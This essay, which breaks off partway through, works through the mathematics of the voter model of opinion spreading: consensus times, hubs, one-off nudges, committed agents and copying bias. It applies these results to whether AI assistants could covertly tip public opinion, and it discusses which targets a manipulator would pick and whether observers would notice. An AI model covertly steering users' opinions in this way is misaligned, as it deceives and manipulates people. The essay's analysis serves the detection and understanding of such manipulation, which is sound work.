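# Whether small nudges decide outcomes in the voter model, and what this means for detecting manipulation of opinion through AI assistants

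## The voter model and three kinds of influence

The voter model is a mathematical model of how opinions spread by imitation. Each agent holds one of two opinions, and a network determines who can influence whom. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. In a finite population, this continues until everyone agrees. Mathematicians and physicists have studied the model since the 1970s, largely because it is simple enough to solve exactly.

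The voter model also suggests an argument about covert influence. If agreement forms slowly and chance alone decides which opinion wins, a small push might decide the outcome instead without anyone noticing. AI assistants seem an obvious source of such pushes because they talk to many people and help them write to one another. Whether the argument works depends on what "small", "push" and "decide" mean in the model.

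### The update rule

*Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) describes a model in which a randomly chosen agent adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. This step repeats until consensus, when all agents hold the same opinion. Agents do not weigh arguments or count how many neighbours hold each opinion, neither opinion is right or wrong, and no news media or other outside force influences anyone. A chosen agent's chance of switching is the fraction of its neighbours who disagree with it. In a population of N agents, N updates make up a round, so each agent updates once per round on average.

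Five agents are enough to see the rule at work. Suppose that everyone can copy everyone else (mathematicians call such a network a complete graph), that Ann and Ben start with the opinion "red", and that Carl, Dina and Emil start with "blue". One possible run goes like this:

| Update | Who updates | Whom they copy | Result | Red agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2 |
| 1 | Carl | Ann | Carl turns red | 3 |
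| 2 | Ben | Carl | no change, both red | 3 |
| 3 | Ann | Dina | Ann turns blue | 2 |
| 4 | Dina | Ben | Dina turns red | 3 |
| 5 | Emil | Ann | no change, both blue | 3 |
| 6 | Ann | Carl | Ann turns red again | 4 |
| 7 | Ben | Dina | no change, both red | 4 |
| 8 | Emil | Dina | Emil turns red | 5 |

Red began in the minority and won after eight updates, or 1.6 rounds. Other draws from the same start would have ended in blue.

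All five final opinions trace back to Ann. Emil copied his from Dina, who got it from Ben, who got it from Carl, who got it from Ann. Ann herself dropped red at the third update and copied it back from Carl, who had copied it from her. Nobody in the model invents an opinion, so every opinion descends from one that somebody held at the start.

### Why copying ends in consensus

Once all five agents hold red, anyone who updates copies red, so no opinion can change again. A state that the process can enter but never leave is called absorbing. On a connected network, where a chain of links joins any two agents, the voter model has exactly two absorbing states, all red and all blue. A mixed population can always change, because it contains at least one pair of neighbours who disagree, and either might copy the other.

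The process must end in one of the two consensus states. In any mixed state, some red agent has a blue neighbour, and that neighbour may update and copy red. If blue agents remain, one of them again sits next to a red agent and can do the same, so everybody can become red in at most N − 1 moves. In the five-agent example, any particular move ("Carl copies Ann") has a chance of one in 20, so four updates in a row bring consensus with a probability of at least one in 20 to the fourth power, or one in 160,000. The true chance is far higher, but this lower bound is enough. Every four updates bring another chance at least that large, so the probability of never reaching consensus is zero.

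Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, state the result with the extra condition that the network is not bipartite, meaning that it cannot be split into two groups with every link running from one group to the other. They need this condition because all agents in their version update at the same time, so two linked agents who disagree and copy each other will keep swapping opinions forever. When agents update one at a time, the first to copy the other ends the disagreement, and the condition is unnecessary.

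The other conditions matter because two groups with no link between them can settle on different opinions, and an infinite population may never reach consensus. Even when consensus is certain, how long it takes is a separate calculation. The result is also hard to believe as a description of people. Redner remarks that one can hardly imagine a large group coming to consensus on anything, and much of the later literature adds features to the model that delay or prevent agreement.

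### Neutral drift

What moves the population towards one consensus or the other? On a complete graph, nothing does, at least not in any direction. Let k of the N agents be red. For red to gain an agent, the draw must pick a blue agent, with probability (N − k)/N, and that agent must pick a red neighbour, with probability k/(N − 1). For red to lose an agent, the draw must pick a red agent, with probability k/N, who must then pick a blue neighbour, with probability (N − k)/(N − 1). Both products come to the same thing:

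k(N − k) / [N(N − 1)]

With two red agents out of five, the number of red agents rises by one with probability 30%, falls by one with probability 30%, and stays the same with probability 40%. With four red agents, these probabilities are 20%, 20% and 60%. Even when red is one agent short of winning, it is as likely to lose an agent at the next step as to gain one.

The expected share of red after the next update therefore equals its current share, and repeating the argument gives the same result for any later time. A random quantity is called a martingale if its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

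This holds on average, but the share of red in a single run drifts at random. Suppose a hundred separate populations of five each start with two red agents. The expected average share of red across the hundred stays at 40% throughout. By the end, every population is at either 0% or 100% red, so red's win probability, the chance that all agents finally hold red, must be 40%. The share changes most often near an even split and rarely near consensus. With 10 red agents in 1,000, only about one update in fifty changes it.

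The word "drift" can mislead here because it has two nearly opposite meanings. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that reach consensus by randomness, including the voter model, from those that reach it by "deterministic drift", a steady pull. Geneticists use "neutral drift" to mean the random wandering of a share when the rules favour neither side, which is how the voter model behaves.

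The plain share is a martingale when all agents have the same number of neighbours. On uneven networks, agents copy well-connected neighbours more often. Starnini and colleagues explain that the conserved quantity then becomes a weighted share, in which an agent with fifty neighbours counts fifty times as much as an agent with one.

### Where the model comes from

Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury published the process in 1973 as a model of spatial conflict, in which rival species compete for territory and a site changes state when one species takes it from the other. Holley and Liggett (1975) used its present name in the title of *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*. In *An Introduction to Infinite Particle Systems*, Durrett (1981) describes the sites as homes in a large idealised city, where each resident is for or against some proposition.

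Holley and Liggett studied an infinite city, using the same backward tracing that led to Ann. Two residents must agree if their lines of copying lead back to the same person. On an infinite grid in one or two dimensions, any two lines eventually meet, so ever larger neighbourhoods come to agree. In three dimensions, two lines may never meet, and both opinions survive.

Geneticists used the same mathematics earlier. In 1958 Patrick Moran modelled how gene variants (alleles) become more or less common in a population of fixed size where, at each step, a copy of one individual replaces another. On a complete graph, this is the voter model with alleles in place of opinions (*Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs*, lecture notes, 2024). Outside influences also have genetic counterparts. Braha and de Aguiar (2026) show in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* that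 agents who never change their opinion have exactly the same effect as mutation, and a bias in copying corresponds to a fitness advantage. Biologists call the win probability the "fixation probability", and physicists call it the "exit probability".

Results from genetics don't always carry over to the voter model, though. In the voter model, the agent who updates copies a neighbour's opinion, while in the Moran process, the individual who acts sends a copy of itself to a neighbour. This difference doesn't affect the outcome when everyone has the same number of contacts, but when the number varies, it reverses which agents a manipulator would best target. According to *Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks* (2012), a new opinion spreads most easily from a well-connected agent in the voter model, while a new mutant spreads most easily from a poorly connected one in the Moran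 process.

### Three ways to interfere

The basic voter model does not include outside influence, so a study of manipulation has to add it. There are at least three ways to do this, and each changes a different part of the model.

A **one-off nudge** changes an agent's opinion once, after which the agent copies others as before. For example, someone persuades Carl to switch to red before the first draw, then leaves the group alone. This changes the population's starting opinions but not the rules.

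A **committed agent**, also called a zealot or stubborn agent, influences others but never changes opinion. Braha and de Aguiar divide the population into free voters, who copy anyone, and zealots. Redner also considers an intermediate case, in which voters change opinion only very rarely.

A **copying bias**, written s, is a small relative excess of switches towards one opinion over switches away from it, present in every exchange. *On a Voter Model with Context-Dependent Opinion Adoption* (Becchetti, Bonifaci and colleagues, 2023) models this bias through acceptance probabilities. An agent picks a neighbour as usual, then adopts the neighbour's opinion with a probability that depends on both its own current opinion and the neighbour's. If agents always accept red but accept blue only 99% of the time, red's gains outnumber its losses by a factor of about 1.01, so s is about 1%.

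The five agents show the difference in numbers. Each row gives the chances for the very next update:

| Influence | Red gains an agent | Red loses an agent | Absorbing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Ann and Ben red) | 30% | 30% | all red, all blue |
| One-off nudge (Carl turned red as well) | 30% | 30% | all red, all blue |
| Committed agent (Ann never changes) | 30% | 15% | all red |
| Copying bias of about 1% towards red | 30% | 29.7% | all red, all blue |

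After a nudge, the share of red is still a martingale, but it starts higher. Under commitment or bias it is no longer a martingale, because a step up is more likely than a step down while both opinions are present. Commitment also removes an absorbing state, because the group can never settle on blue if Ann never gives up red. If each side had a committed agent, the group could never settle on either opinion.

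### What "decisive" could mean

In the eight-update run, Ann's starting opinion decided the final outcome. If someone had persuaded her to start blue, the same draws would have turned the whole group blue by the second update. Persuading Ben to start blue would not have changed the final outcome. Every run eventually has an agent like Ann, but nobody can identify that agent before the draws, so knowing that one exists does not help a would-be manipulator choose whom to persuade.

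A useful definition of decisive influence has to be forward-looking, and there are two candidates. An influence can be decisive because it **changes the win probability substantially**, for instance by raising red's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, or because it **changes who is ahead on a fixed date**, such as the day of a referendum, when a bare majority wins even without consensus.

An influence can change the result of a vote while barely changing the chance that an opinion eventually spreads to everyone. Suppose that 499 of 1,000 agents are red on the morning of a referendum. Turning two blue agents red gives red a majority, so red wins the referendum, but its chance of eventually becoming everyone's opinion rises only from 49.9% to 50.1%. Conversely, an influence might greatly change which opinion is likely to win eventually but have little effect on next month's poll.

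### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the case for worrying about small nudges can be set out as a chain:

1. Consensus forms slowly.
2. Because it forms slowly, the outcome stays open for a long time and remains sensitive to small disturbances.
3. A small influence on a few agents can therefore decide which opinion wins.
4. Such influence is hard to see, because the share of each opinion wanders even when nobody interferes.
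5. AI assistants can exert influence of this kind, either in direct conversation or through AI-mediated communication, that is, exchange between people in which an AI system writes, edits, summarises or explains what is said.

It can be shown by calculation that the voter model reaches consensus slowly. The inference that it is therefore sensitive to small influences is much less secure, and most of the argument rests on it. Slow consensus gives a nudge time to grow, but it also gives later randomness time to erase it, and slowness alone does not establish which effect is stronger. The claim that a small influence decides the outcome covers several different claims. The influence may be a nudge, a committed agent or a bias, and "decides" may refer to the final consensus or to the state of opinion on a particular date. "Small" may mean that the influence affects few agents or that it affects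 all of them weakly.

How hard influence is to see depends on whether an observer has only a record of changing opinions or can question the assistant itself. AI assistants do not obviously fit any one of the three kinds of influence. A single persuasive conversation looks like a one-off nudge. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer, whatever they reply, looks more like a committed agent, and a writing tool that slightly shifts the wording of millions of messages in one direction looks like a copying bias.

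## How long consensus takes

If people change their opinions only by copying others, an evenly split population of 1,000 takes about 700 rounds on average to reach consensus, and a population of a million takes about 700,000. The first premise of the argument therefore holds for the basic model. The reason for the delay is easiest to see by starting from the final opinions and tracing each one back to its source.

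### Tracing opinions backwards

In the five-agent run, every final opinion traced back to Ann. To see when the lines of descent join, place a marker on each agent after the eighth update. Then read the table from the bottom up, and whenever an agent copied someone, move that agent's marker to the person copied. Update 8 moves Emil's marker to Dina, who already has one. From then on the two travel together, because the opinions they track share the same earlier history. Update 7 brings Ben's marker to Dina as well, and update 6 brings Ann's to Carl, which leaves two groups. Update 4 moves Dina's group to Ben, update 2 moves it on to Carl, where it joins the other group, and update 1 takes all five markers to Ann. (Updates 5 and 3 move nothing, because Emil and Ann no longer carry a marker.)

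Each marker takes a random walk through the network, and walks that meet merge permanently. Mathematicians call this correspondence between copying forwards in time and walking backwards "duality". Once all the walks have merged, the final opinion is the one that the agent at the end of the remaining walk held at the start. *Voter Model stability with respect to conservative noises* (2025) uses this fact.

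If every agent starts with a different opinion, the consensus time equals the time all the walks take to merge. With two opinions, consensus comes no later than that and may come earlier, because two walks that have not merged can end at agents who started with the same opinion (Fernley and Hirsch, 2026, *The voter model on the hyperbolic graph*).

On a complete graph with j walks remaining, an update merges two of them if the updating agent carries a walk, which has probability j/N, and copies another agent that carries one, which has probability (j − 1)/(N − 1). The next merger therefore takes (N − 1)/[j(j − 1)] rounds on average. In a population of 1,000, the first 990 mergers take only about 99 rounds. The last nine take about 900, and the final merger accounts for about 500 of those, because two walks among 1,000 agents seldom meet.

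Full merging thus takes about N rounds. If opinions start evenly split, j separate walks all end at agents with the same opinion with probability 2/2^j. For the last two walks this probability is 1/2, so half the time consensus does not require them to meet. Allowing for this at every stage lowers the average time to consensus from N rounds to N ln 2, or about 0.69N.

### The formula for any starting share

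The standard derivation works forwards, and Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, give it in full. Let T(x) be the average number of rounds to consensus on a complete graph when a share x of the agents is red. One update takes 1/N of a round. Red's equal chances of gaining and losing an agent, which move the share by 1/N, are each close to x(1 − x) in a large population. The time from x is the time for one update plus the average time from wherever that update leads:

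T(x) = 1/N + x(1 − x)[T(x + 1/N) + T(x − 1/N)] + [1 − 2x(1 − x)]T(x)

This is called a backward equation, because it treats the average time as a function of the starting point. Rearranging gives

T(x + 1/N) − 2T(x) + T(x − 1/N) = −1/[N x(1 − x)]

For large N the left side is close to the second derivative of T divided by N², so

T″(x) = −N/[x(1 − x)] = −N[1/x + 1/(1 − x)]

A population that already agrees needs no time, so T(0) = T(1) = 0. Integrating twice with these conditions gives

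T(x) = −N[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. An even split gives the longest time, N ln 2. With 1,000 agents that is 693 rounds, against 325 if red starts with 10%. If a single agent is red, consensus takes only about seven rounds on average, because red nearly always dies out at once. In the rare runs where that one opinion spreads to everybody, Sood and colleagues' formula for the conditional time gives about 1,000 rounds.

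### Distance, hubs and bottlenecks

Most people can copy only some of the population, which can affect how long consensus takes. Sood and Redner's *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs* restates the known results for regular lattices, where agents copy only their nearest neighbours. The consensus time grows as N² in one dimension, as N ln N in two and as N in three or more. These differences come from how long the backward walks take to meet. A random walk needs about L² rounds to cover a distance L, and two walks on a ring may start N/2 places apart, so they take on the order of N² rounds to meet. On a two-dimensional grid the distance is only about the square root of N, which a walk covers in about N rounds, but the walks can pass each other without meeting, which adds the logarithm. In three dimensions the walks spread through the whole population well before they are likely to meet, so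 the time grows as it does on the complete graph.

Hubs have the opposite effect. For networks in which agents have unequal numbers of contacts, Sood and Redner found that N in the complete-graph formula gives way to a smaller effective population:

N_eff = N × (mean degree)² / (mean squared degree)

An agent's degree is its number of contacts, and x now stands for the share weighted by degree. A random walk visits agents in proportion to their degree, so the chance that two independent walks are on the same agent is exactly 1/N_eff. Hubs raise this chance because walks visit them more often. Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, describes the same effect forwards in time: a few hubs "control" many poorly connected neighbours, so fewer agents are effectively independent.

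Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in a hundred has 1,000 contacts and everyone else has ten. The mean degree is 19.9 and the mean squared degree is 10,099, so N_eff is about 39,200. From an even weighted split, consensus takes about 27,000 rounds instead of 693,000. Sood and colleagues simulated a more uneven network of 200,000 agents, with a mean degree of eight and a long tail of hubs. In the run they show, consensus came after 1,742 rounds, while an evenly split complete graph of that size would need about 139,000 on average.

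The formula assumes that the degrees of linked agents are unrelated. This assumption seems to matter little. When Sood and colleagues simulated networks where the degrees were related, consensus times were within 15% of those on networks where they were not. Fernley and Hirsch have since proved that the formula gives the right order of growth on a family of networks where most links are local and hubs have long-range links.

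Bottlenecks slow consensus more. Sood and colleagues also simulated two groups of 10,000 agents, each a complete graph, which started with opposite opinions. When each agent had 100 links to the other group, the two groups' opinion shares converged in about 100 rounds, then drifted together until consensus after 6,437 rounds. With one such link per agent, the shares drifted almost independently. An extreme case is a network where links between random pairs are only just dense enough to form a large connected cluster. The cluster holds around N^(2/3) of the N agents, but *Meeting and coalescence times for random walks in the largest component* (2026) proves that consensus within it still takes on the order of N rounds. If N is a million, roughly 10,000 agents take on the order of a million rounds to reach consensus.

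### When copying runs one way

Links can be one-way, as when many people read a columnist who has never heard of them. Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2025), in *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks*, study random networks with such links and give a formula for the average consensus time that includes the constant as well as the order of growth. The average is the complete-graph time multiplied by a factor that depends on how many sources each agent copies and, far more strongly, on how many agents copy that agent.

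Consensus comes faster when a few agents are copied by many others, but its speed hardly changes when a few agents copy from many sources. If everyone copies from ten sources, but one agent in a hundred has 505 agents copying it while the rest have five, the factor is 0.037, and a million evenly split agents need about 26,000 rounds. With the links reversed, every agent has ten others copying it, but one in a hundred copies from 505 sources and the rest from five. The factor is then 0.995, practically the same as on a complete graph.

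An earlier theorem covers networks like these, where the number of links per agent has a fixed upper limit. Avena and colleagues conjecture that the same formula holds for networks with ever larger hubs, and their simulations with up to 3,000 agents agree with it. In the simulations, a minority of very slow runs pulled the mean consensus time above the median, so the mean is a poor guide to how long a single run will take.

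### Slowness as a mark of balance

All these times assume that neither opinion has an advantage. If there is instead a copying bias s towards red, the share of red, x, rises by about s x(1 − x) per round in a large population. The odds of red, x/(1 − x), then grow by a factor of about e^s each round, so going from even odds to N to one takes about (ln N)/s rounds.

Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy (2020), in *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents*, prove that with a fixed bias the average consensus time grows as ln N, and their simulations match an estimate of this kind. When the bias is weak, chance eliminates the last few dissenters sooner than the smooth curve suggests. Czaplicka, Charalambous and colleagues (2022), in *Biased-voter model*, derive an approximation that takes this into account. For a copying bias s and an even split, it comes to

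(ln(sN) + 0.577)/s rounds

and is accurate when sN is large. With a bias of 1% and a million agents, the result is about 980 rounds, against 693,000 without bias. Making the population a thousand times larger adds about 690 rounds to the biased time, while the unbiased time rises to 693 million. The logarithm also appears in a variant where an outside influence acts on agents who sometimes ignore their neighbours, according to *Ordering-disordering dynamics of the q-voter model under random external bias* (2025).

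Consensus is slow in the voter model because the two opinions are almost perfectly balanced. A lasting bias upsets that balance and noticeably shortens the time to consensus, unless its strength s is smaller than about 1/N (one in a million here). This weakens the argument that small influences matter because consensus is slow. Someone who fears a steady bias in every exchange can't also assume the very long consensus times of the neutral model, whatever the bias does to the win probability. A one-off nudge leaves the model's rules unchanged, so consensus remains slow.

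### From rounds to years

If each of a million people copies somebody once a week, a round lasts a week, and consensus takes N ln 2 rounds, or about 13,300 years. At one copy a day, it would still take 1,900 years. At one copy a week, the network with hubs described above needs about 520 years, and a 1% bias on the complete graph reduces the time to 19 years. With no bias, a million software agents that each copy once a second reach consensus in about eight days.

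The figure of 13,300 years is not a forecast, because the basic model ignores that over such a period people die, new people arrive and the issue itself disappears. In any sizable human population, consensus is too far off to matter much, so the useful quantity is the share of people who hold each opinion on a given date.

The backward walks also show how far that share is likely to wander. Choose two agents at random after t rounds on a complete graph. They can disagree only if their walks have not yet merged, which has a probability of about exp(−2t/N), and if the two walks end at agents who disagreed at the start. Disagreement within a population therefore shrinks on average by the factor exp(−2t/N). The expected share stays at x, so what disappears as disagreement inside each population reappears as differences between populations that began alike. The variance of the share after t rounds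 is

x(1 − x)[1 − exp(−2t/N)]

The diffusion equation that Sood and colleagues derive for the share gives the same result. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical distance from the starting share. From an even split, with one copy per person per week, it comes to:

| Time | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.2 points | 0.07 points |
| One year | 16 points | 0.5 points |
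| Ten years | 40 points | 1.6 points |
| A hundred years | 50 points | 5.1 points |

Fifty points is the maximum, because by then practically every population is all red or all blue.

The figures for a million people are small even though, after a year of copying, everyone's opinion traces back to one of only about 19,000 people. This is because 19,000 people drawn at random from an evenly split population will also be split almost evenly.

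Hubs make the share fluctuate more. On the network where one person in a hundred has 1,000 contacts, replacing N with N_eff implies that the degree-weighted share typically moves 2.6 points in the first year. Simulations by Avena and colleagues support this diffusion model for networks whose mean degree stays finite as they grow, though the exact speed of diffusion also depends on how the nodes are linked.

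Under these assumptions, an opinion's current share in a large, well-mixed population is a good guide to its share a year later. If 51% of a million people are red today, red will have lost its majority a year from now in only about one run in forty. With a thousand people instead of a million, red will have lost its majority in nearly half of runs.

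## What changing a few opinions once can do

Suppose someone persuades 100 of 10,000 people to switch from blue to red, then leaves them alone. If everyone has the same number of contacts, red's win probability rises by exactly one percentage point, whether the network takes 7,000 rounds to reach consensus or 100 million. So for one-off nudges, the argument's second premise is wrong about the final consensus, because slowness doesn't make it more sensitive. Votes on a fixed date are a partial exception, and a single convert can matter far more if that person is a hub.

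### The win probability

On a regular network, where all agents have the same number of contacts, red's expected share never changes, so its chance of winning equals its starting share. In a network of 10,000 agents, starting with 5,100 red agents instead of 5,000 raises red's chance of winning from 50% to 51%.

Uneven networks need a correction. Take two linked agents who disagree, i with k_i contacts and j with k_j. At any update, i copies j with probability 1/(N k_i), because the draw must pick i and i must then pick j. The reverse has probability 1/(N k_j). If j is a hub, j adopts i's opinion less often than i adopts j's, so the plain share tends to move towards the hub's side. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, restored the balance by counting each agent in proportion to its degree. The expected weighted change is then k_i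 × 1/(N k_i) = 1/N in one direction and k_j × 1/(N k_j) = 1/N in the other. The two cancel for every linked pair, so the degree-weighted share is a martingale, and the earlier reasoning gives

win probability of red = (sum of the degrees of red agents) / (sum of all degrees)

*Voter Model Meets Rumour Spreading* (Gauy, Abramishvili and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to four agents with two, two, three and one contacts. If only the agent with three contacts starts with the red opinion, red wins with probability 3/8, which is higher than its initial share of 1/4.

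### What one convert is worth

Turning agent i from blue to red therefore raises red's win probability by

k_i / (N × mean degree)

which is 1/N on a regular network. The effects of several converts simply add up. *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) gives a neat proof: let every agent start with an opinion of its own. Exactly one of these opinions will take over, so the chance that either i's or j's does so is the sum of their separate chances.

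In any given history of draws, a single agent's starting opinion decides the winner, as Ann's did. So k_i/(N × mean degree) is also the proportion of histories in which converting agent i decides the outcome. *Dynamical noise sensitivity for the voter model* (Amir, Angel and colleagues, 2021) describes the decisive agent as a random dictator, whom the copying process selects without regard to anyone's opinion.

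In the example of 100 converts among 10,000, the dictator is one of the converts in 1% of histories. In the other 99%, the conversions don't change which opinion wins.

### The centre of a star

In a star, one agent at the centre is linked to every other agent, and the agents on the rim have no other links. With 10,000 agents, the centre has 9,999 links and the rim agents have one each, 9,999 in total, so the centre accounts for half of the sum of degrees. If only the centre is red, red wins with probability 1/2, as Sood and colleagues point out. This is because a backward walk alternates between the centre and the rim, spending half its time at each.

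Consensus on a star is also very fast, taking about three rounds at any size according to Sood and Redner's formula. The formula leaves out the wait for every agent on the rim to update at least once, which takes about ten rounds with 10,000 agents. With the same number of agents, consensus takes about 6,900 rounds on an evenly split complete graph and on the order of 100 million on a ring, yet a single agent's influence is one in 10,000 on both. Slow consensus therefore doesn't explain individual influence, since a single agent can have far more influence on a star than on a ring.

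Less extreme hubs also matter. In the earlier population of a million, where one person in a hundred has 1,000 contacts and the rest have ten, the hubs hold just over half of the total weight. Converting 100 hubs adds half a percentage point to the win probability, while converting 100 other people adds 0.005 percentage points.

Hubs also act quickly. Suchecki and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 agents in which the better-connected half started with one opinion and the other half with the opposite opinion. On average over 1,000 runs, the population soon moved towards the better-connected half's opinion. According to their equation, the gap between the plain share and the weighted share shrinks by a factor of e each round. If all the hubs in the population of a million start red and everyone else starts blue, red's expected share rises from 1% to about 48% in three rounds. Such a campaign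 could swing a vote, but people would almost certainly notice it.

### Copying and pushing

The results above assume that the agent who updates copies a neighbour. Suppose instead that a randomly chosen agent imposes its opinion on a random neighbour, as in the Moran process. Agent j then adopts i's opinion if i is chosen and picks j, which has probability 1/(N k_i). For the expected changes in the weighted average opinion to cancel across each link, each agent's weight must be proportional to 1/k, so hubs count least.

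Sood and colleagues found that the centre of a star then has influence of order 1/N². The reason is easy to follow. Nearly every draw picks an agent on the rim, who overwrites the centre. To pass its opinion on at all, the centre has to act first, with probability 1/N, and its single convert on the rim must then prevail against everyone else, which again has a probability of about 1/N. A third rule, under which the draw picks a link and one of its two ends at random copies the other, gives all agents equal influence. For a star of 10,000 agents, the win probability of an opinion that starts with one agent is:

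| Update rule | It starts at the centre | It starts on the rim |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies a neighbour | 50% | 0.005% |
| A random link, either end copies | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| An agent pushes its opinion onto a neighbour | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

So whether well-connected people decide what others think depends on who starts the exchange. A celebrity gains influence when people look up the celebrity's opinion and copy it. But if thousands of people send the celebrity messages and the celebrity adopts whatever opinion arrives last, the same links make the celebrity's own opinion short-lived. When links run one way, *Random walks and diffusion on networks* gives a first approximation in which your influence grows with the number of agents who can copy you, if opinions spread by copying, and falls with the number who can push their opinions onto you, if they spread by pushing.

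### Choosing whom to convert

Because individual effects add up, the best targets are easy to find. *A Note on Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Social Networks* (Even-Dar and Shapira, 2007) considers a company with a fixed budget that wants as many people as possible to use its product at a target date. If every convert costs the same and the date is far off, the best targets are the agents with the highest degree. If costs differ, the company faces the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited budget, and fast algorithms can get as close to the best answer as desired.

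A short deadline can change which people have the most influence. Suppose one person has 50 contacts, each of whom has 100 contacts, and another has ten contacts, each of whom has only two. If everyone updates once at the same time, an average of 0.5 people will copy the first person and five will copy the second. In the long run, though, the first person's opinion counts five times as much as the second's.

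Hassin and Peleg, whose bounds Shirzadi and colleagues report, proved that a handful of converts can be enough for a win probability of one half, as on the star, but that a probability of 1 − ε requires on the order of √(N/ε) converts. A link between a convert and an outsider adds equally to the total degree of each camp, so a small group can exceed one half only through links among its own members. In a population of a million, a win probability of 90% requires about 2,800 converts even on the most favourable network, where the converts all know one another and each outsider knows only one person, a convert.

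An early nudge on a new question, when some people have no opinion yet, has much more effect than the same nudge on an old one. Gauy and colleagues study a version in which undecided agents adopt the first opinion they copy and never return to having none. In their four-agent example, red's win probability rises from 3/8 to 5/8 if one agent holds red, one holds blue and the other two are undecided, because on average one and a half of the undecided agents will adopt red first. On a complete graph, the share of red among agents who already hold an opinion is a martingale. If only 100 of 10,000 agents hold an opinion, changing one of those opinions therefore shifts the win probability by one percentage point, 100 times the usual amount.

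Choosing the best people to convert is easy only when people copy both opinions equally readily. In *Invasion Dynamics in the Biased Voter Process*, Durocher, Karras and colleagues (2022) prove that a bias towards either opinion makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly on every large network. On a regular network, where everyone has the same number of links, the arrangement of the converts makes no difference without bias, but with a very slight bias in their favour they do best when they have as few links as possible to people who hold the other opinion.

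### Sensitive, but to what?

A straight line relates the number of converts on a regular network to red's win probability. Both chaos and tipping points would look different.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state usually grow. Physicists test for this with "damage spreading", a method described in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*. They run two copies of a model with the same random numbers but slightly different starts, and see whether the difference spreads or disappears. *The influence of an individual opinion in the Sznajd Model* applies the test to one person's changed opinion in a model where agents who agree persuade their neighbours. In that model, the change either dies out or spreads over the whole population.

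The voter model has the same two endings, and their odds are easy to calculate. With identical random draws, the two copies differ only in the agents whose opinions trace back to the converted agent. On a regular network, the expected number of such agents stays at one however long consensus takes, because the conversion's gains and losses cancel exactly on average. On a large complete graph, the conversion's effect survives after t rounds with probability of about 1/(1 + t). After a year of weekly copying, it survives in about one run in 53, and in those runs it has reached about 53 agents on average.

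At a tipping point, the line would bend sharply, because a few more converts would make victory likely. This can happen in threshold models, where agents switch once enough of their neighbours have switched. In the voter model, each additional convert raises the chance of victory by the same amount, so the line is straight.

The final outcome is nevertheless fragile in one respect. Amir and colleagues compared two kinds of disturbance, using the link rule, which on a regular network comes to the same thing as copying. If they redrew a share ε of the starting opinions at random, the winner changed with probability of at most ε. If they instead replaced a share ε of the copying events with fresh random ones, the dictator stayed the same with probability

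1 / [1 + (N − 1)ε]

With 10,000 agents and 1% of events replaced, this is about 1%, so the new winner is almost unrelated to the old one. Changing only the order of events has less effect. A bound in *Voter Model stability with respect to conservative noises* implies that if each pair of consecutive events on a regular network has a 1% chance of being swapped, the winner has at most about a 6% chance of changing, however large the population.

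The winner therefore depends heavily on who happens to copy whom. Random changes to these choices favour neither opinion, so they do not change either opinion's probability of winning. To gain an advantage, a manipulator would have to know all the later choices in advance or introduce a copying bias that tilts them towards one opinion.

A manipulator has time to nudge again because the process is slow. On a regular network, each additional convert raises the win probability by 1/N, so converting one blue agent per round among 10,000 agents raises it by one percentage point every 100 rounds. But this is a lasting campaign, and its effect comes from the number of people it converts.

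### Near ties and fixed dates

A small lead can matter much more in a vote on a fixed date. Take a million people on a complete graph, exactly evenly split, who each copy somebody once a week. Someone converts 1,000 of them to red. Using the standard deviations from the last section and treating the share as normally distributed, red's chance of a majority is:

| Time from nudge to vote | Red's chance of a majority |
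|---|---|
| One week | 92% |
| One year | 58% |
| Ten years | 52.5% |
| A hundred years | 50.8% |

Red's chance of eventually winning everybody over is 50.1%. The nudge matters less over time because neutral drift builds up while the expected lead stays at a tenth of a percentage point. But drift in a population this large is slow enough that a small lead still matters a year later. This part of the premise holds, but only for close votes. If blue starts with 51%, the same 1,000 converts raise red's chance a year later from 2.5% to 3.9%.

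Amir and colleagues leave open how long copying must continue before the result of such a vote becomes as sensitive as the final consensus to who happens to copy whom and when. They expect the answer to depend on the network.

When a vote is nearly tied, any single agent may have decided it. In the evenly split population of a million, converting one agent changes the result of a vote a year later in about one run in 13,000, and changes the final consensus in one run in a million. As with Ann, nobody can tell beforehand whose conversion will change the result.

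## What agents who never change can do

A committed agent influences others for as long as it stays committed. On a complete graph with N ordinary agents, about one of them copies each committed agent in every round. This pull is weak, but nothing in pure copying opposes it, so its effects accumulate. Slow consensus therefore makes some small influences powerful, because committed agents have a long time to act. The effect is largest when only one side has committed agents, and much smaller when many people in the population already never change their opinions.

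### When only one side has them

A backward walk stops when it reaches a committed agent, because that agent copies nobody. On a finite connected network, every walk eventually reaches one. If all the committed agents hold red, every opinion will eventually trace back to a red source, so red is certain to win, whatever its starting share. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, point out that one committed agent is enough in any finite population. They also find that if small groups persuade more people than their numbers would suggest, both opinions can persist in a very large population despite the committed agents.

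How fast does red gain? Let Z committed agents hold red, and let x be red's share among the N ordinary agents, where N is much larger than Z. Copying among ordinary agents leaves the expected share unchanged, as before. An agent who updates copies a committed agent with a probability of about Z/N, and this adds a red agent only if the one updating was blue, which has probability 1 − x. The expected share therefore rises by (Z/N)(1 − x) per round. The gap that remains, 1 − x, closes at rate Z/N, and the expected gain after t rounds is

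(1 − x)[1 − exp(−Zt/N)]

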